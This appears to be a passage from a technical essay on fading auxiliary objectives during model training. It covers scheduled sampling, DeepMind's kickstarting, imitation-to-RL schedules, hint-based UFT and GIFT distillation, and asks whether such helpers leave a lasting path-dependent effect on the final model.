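The first term trains the model to predict the first symbol. The second is ordinary training on the second symbol, given the real first one. In the third, the model generates the first symbol, z, and the real second symbol is independent of it, so the best prediction is P₂, the overall frequency of each second symbol, whatever z is.

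Suppose half of all sentences are "dogs bark" and half are "cats purr". When the training sentence is "dogs bark", the model may replace "dogs" with "cats", and the loss then teaches it to say "bark" after "cats". For a given ε, the best probability of "bark" after "dogs" is

ε + (1 − ε)/2 = (1 + ε)/2

This probability is 1 in ordinary training, 0.75 when ε is 0.5, and 0.5 when ε reaches 0. At ε = 0, the ideal model ignores the first word, and half its sentences are "dogs purr" or "cats bark". Stopping at ε = 0.1 hardly helps, because the probability is still only 0.55.

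A run that used only the model's own words from the start would have the same optimum, so path dependence isn't the cause of the problem here. If the scheduled run converged fully, it would "limit to" that method as promised, and the result would be bad. A scheduled run has the same optimum as the loss it ends on, so one should check that this loss represents the intended method before asking whether the fade reaches it. For the 2020 hybrid of amplification and debate, this means checking that the human's unaided answers are good and that there are no unwanted fixed points.

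Huszár guessed that the method did so well in the competition because training had stopped before it converged. If so, path dependence may have helped, because the model kept some of what it had learned while training still used the real words. In the two-word example, an expert who saw "cats" and supplied "purr" would remove the problem.

### A teacher whose weight falls to zero

Kickstarting, a method from DeepMind, comes closer to the standard form L_target + λ(t)·L_aux. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained game-playing agents with the loss

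L_RL + λ_k·H(π_T‖π_S)

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss and H is the cross-entropy between the actions of a trained teacher and those of the student, in states the student reaches. They wanted λ_k to become zero eventually, so that the student would act purely for its own rewards. They compare the teacher to an entropy bonus, which encourages an agent to try random actions without being meant to turn it into a random agent.

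The test had 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, with the score on each task capped at the human level of 100. The teacher, a small network, scored 39.7. A large network trained without a teacher reached 51.9 after 10 billion frames of experience. With the teacher's weight held constant at 1 or 2, the same large network reached only about 41, barely above the teacher's score. The table shows the results when the weight fell linearly to zero. The third column is the total auxiliary weight Λ, in billions of frames.

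| Starting weight | Frames until zero | Total weight Λ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.5 | 59.4 |
| 1 | 2 billion | 1 | 60.8 |
| 2 | 1 billion | 1 | 60.5 |
| 1 | 4 billion | 2 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 2 billion | 2 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 4 billion | 4 | 50.3 |

All six students trained on the reward alone for at least 6 billion frames, yet they finished up to 10 points apart. Schedules with the same total weight gave similar scores. That would be expected if the gradient flows of the two losses commuted, but six runs are far too few to establish that they do. A moderate amount of teaching helped a lot, but too much left the student no better than one with no teacher.

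The network without a teacher was still improving when training stopped, so these scores aren't true endpoints. A head start from the teacher isn't the whole explanation for the students' lead. If it were, the lead should stay constant when measured in frames, but one student's lead kept growing after the teacher's influence had almost gone. That student's λ_k was tuned automatically and was almost negligible after 2 billion frames. By Schmitt and colleagues' figures, it reached a score of 30 about 0.9 billion frames before the network without a teacher, 40 about 1.9 billion before, and 50 about 2.8 billion before.

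On some tasks the difference was more drastic. In one version of laser tag, the agent had to find and tag a single opponent in a maze. Encounters were so rare that neither the general agent without a teacher nor an agent trained only on this task learned to play. A student with several teachers mastered it, because one of them had learned a version with three opponents, where rewards come more often. (The tuning process quickly cut the weight of the teacher that had failed to learn the single-opponent game.)

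Schmitt and colleagues welcome this kind of path dependence. They hope kickstarting might produce complex agents that "would not have been possible to train from scratch".

### When the model chooses its own training data

Laser tag shows a kind of path dependence that training on a fixed dataset doesn't have. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two gradients. The supervised gradient averages over a fixed collection of examples, while the reinforcement learning gradient averages over the model's own samples, weighted by reward. In reinforcement learning, an early objective can therefore change the later training data too.

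Take a slot machine with two arms. Arm A always pays ½ and arm B always pays 1. The policy has one weight θ and pulls B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its expected reward is ½ + ½p, which has the gradient

½p(1 − p)

The gradient always points towards B, so the target has one best policy and no barrier on the way to it. But the gradient is tiny when p is tiny. If p starts at one in a million, the policy would need about 200 million steps to reach even odds, using the exact gradient and a learning rate of 0.01.

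Real training has to estimate the gradient from samples, which makes the problem worse. Suppose each step of the fixed-objective run uses GRPO with a group of eight pulls. In 15,000 steps the policy makes 120,000 pulls, and there is an 89% chance that none of them is B. In that case, GRPO never updates the policy.

If we add a demonstrator who always pulls B, the imitation loss is −ln p, and its gradient pushes θ up at a rate of 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small. About 1,200 steps of imitation at full weight raise p to 10%. If λ then drops to zero, more than half of all groups will contain at least one pull of B, so GRPO can reinforce it. Even with the plain exact gradient, p passes 50% after about 2,700 more steps and reaches 89% after 5,000. The earlier imitation determines this result, even though the helper's weight is zero throughout the final phase.

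A bad helper can slow learning instead. A policy that starts at even odds and trains on the reward alone, with the exact gradient, would pull B 98.5% of the time after 15,000 steps. If a helper that favours A first lowers the chance of pulling B to 0.1%, the policy will need about 200,000 steps of reward training to get back to even odds. An entropy bonus doesn't reliably fix this, because its gradient also vanishes as the chance of pulling B approaches zero.

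In the double well, the helper's effect lasted because a barrier separated two minima. Here it lasts because the landscape is nearly flat far from the optimum. In theory, training recovers if it runs long enough, but that may take far longer than is practical.

DAgger's labels come from an expert, who supplies the right action in every state the learner reaches, even if the learner would never have tried that action. A low starting probability therefore doesn't remove the gradient. The amplification and debate hybrid would also end on imitation, so a low starting probability is less of a worry there than in schemes that end on reward.

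Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, draw a related distinction between making a useful behaviour reachable and improving behaviour the model can already reach. A helper objective that makes a behaviour reachable should have a much more lasting effect than one that improves already reachable behaviour. Most methods that fade out imitation for language models probably do some of each.

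### Worked solutions that get shorter

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, fade out hints. The model gets a problem together with the first l sentences of a worked solution, and has to finish it. Training maximises

reward − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·Σ_{h<l} ln π(a*_h|s*_h)

The first two terms apply to the part the model writes, and the last trains it to predict each step of the hint. The objective is SFT when the hint is a complete solution and ordinary reinforcement learning when there is no hint.

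The hint can be up to five sentences long, and the chance of including each sentence falls from 95% to 5% along a cosine curve over 300 steps. The random lengths make the change gradual, since removing a whole sentence from every hint at once would be a sizeable jump. At the end of the fade, about 23% of problems still come with some hint. The last 200 of the 500 steps are plain reinforcement learning with no hints.

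The theory behind the method extends the two-armed example to many more arms. It treats a solution as a path through a tree, with B choices at each of H steps and only one correct leaf. Liu and colleagues prove that for any reinforcement learning algorithm without hints, there is a problem on which it must try at least B^H/4 leaves to reach a 50% success rate. With hints, the number of leaves a version of their algorithm must try grows only like B·H⁵·(ln B)². For two choices at each of 100 steps, B^H/4 is about 3 × 10²⁹, while H⁵ is 10¹⁰. The bound is for the worst case, and a pretrained model's initial guesses about which branches to try are already fairly good. The theorem is also about speed, since an algorithm without hints would eventually find the same leaf.

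Small models behaved somewhat as the theory suggests. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, plain reinforcement learning rarely produced a correct answer, but the model with hints found one at every step. A model six times as large could find correct answers without hints, and the hints made less difference to its final accuracy.

One of their comparisons helps show whether a faded loss has a lasting effect. They also trained a model with the same hints but without the term for predicting them, and both versions ended with the same 200 steps of plain reinforcement learning. For small models, the version with the prediction term did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The version without it did worse, and with Llama-3.2-1B it did worse than SFT alone. The difference must come from the prediction term, even though it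 had been absent for the last 200 steps, but a longer final phase might have reduced the difference.

### Imitation that never quite leaves

Zhang and colleagues lower the imitation share μ to 0.05 and hold it there. They report that this method clearly improved maths accuracy over plain reinforcement learning, with 60.8% against 52.1% on the AMC problems and 17.9% against 8.5% on the harder 2025 AIME. Accuracy was lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, at 43.3% against 45.8%. The model's maths answers averaged 6,081 tokens, almost the same as the 6,132 in the expert's solutions and over four times the length of the answers from plain reinforcement learning.

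Imitation still had 5% of the weight when training ended. That may be enough to keep the answers long, so their length may not be a leftover from early training. This ambiguity is the main reason to require that λ reach zero before attributing a result to path dependence.

The researchers also tried a schedule that can reach zero, on tasks where the model has to call software tools. It sets

μ = max(0, τ − average reward)

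so imitation stops once the average reward passes a threshold τ. With τ at 0.5, the final score was 78.1, compared with 77.1 for plain reinforcement learning. With τ at 0.7, it was only 75.6, probably because the model had to go on imitating after it was already doing fairly well. Under such a rule the schedule depends on the run. A lucky early streak lowers μ sooner, and a later slump brings imitation back, so two seeds can follow different schedules even with identical settings.

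Keeping μ fixed worked less well than lowering it, and sometimes worse than leaving imitation out. *Residual Advantage* (2026) also found constant mixtures weaker when it tested the proposal in *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) to distill first and then do reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two-stage method scored 28.4 on average, while a constant mixture scored 26.1, only half a point above reinforcement learning alone.

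### Two ways to fade out the same teacher

*GIFT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of withdrawing the same teacher. The teacher is the model itself with the reference solution in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the solution. The simplest fade lowers the weight of this distillation loss to zero. The paper's own method keeps the weight at 1 but applies the loss to fewer and fewer tokens. The loss covers every token for the first ten steps and none by step 78, leaving only GRPO for the last 19 of 96 steps.

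To decide which tokens to drop, the method splits each token's distillation gradient into a part along the reward gradient and a part perpendicular to it. It first drops tokens whose distillation gradient opposes the reward gradient. It keeps tokens with the largest perpendicular part longest, because they push the model in directions that the reward gradient can't supply. Tokens in groups where every answer earned the same reward have no reward gradient and rank in between. The two-armed example suggests that a helper matters most for these tokens, yet only 11% of them still received distillation at step 70.

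The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.67% |
| GRPO alone | 76.64% |
| GRPO with distillation on every token | 77.49% |
| Distillation, then GRPO | 77.37% |
| Distillation weight fades to zero | 76.09% |
| Number of distilled tokens fades to zero | 78.96% |

Two fades that both end on GRPO differ by almost 3 points, which is weak evidence that how the teacher is faded out matters, as well as whether it is. Two of the three test sets have only 30 problems each, and the whole difference amounts to fewer than three problems. Li and colleagues also found the best schedule by trying seven on the same test sets. Removing the teacher at step 50 or step 90 instead of step 78 lowered the average to about 77.5%, which looks more like noise than a sharp optimum.

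A final phase on the target objective can erase a helper's influence only if it changes the model. The first two rows show that a full run of GRPO barely changed average accuracy, so 19 steps of it were unlikely to undo what the teacher had taught.

Li and colleagues say that the last phase "grounds final behavior purely in the outcome-driven objective", and also that the teacher makes the final model better. Taken strictly, these claims can't both be true. If the final behaviour depended only on the reward, a run without the teacher would reach the same behaviour, and the teacher could at most speed up training. If their reported gain is real, either GRPO hadn't converged or the finished model still depends on the teacher, which was removed 19 steps earlier.
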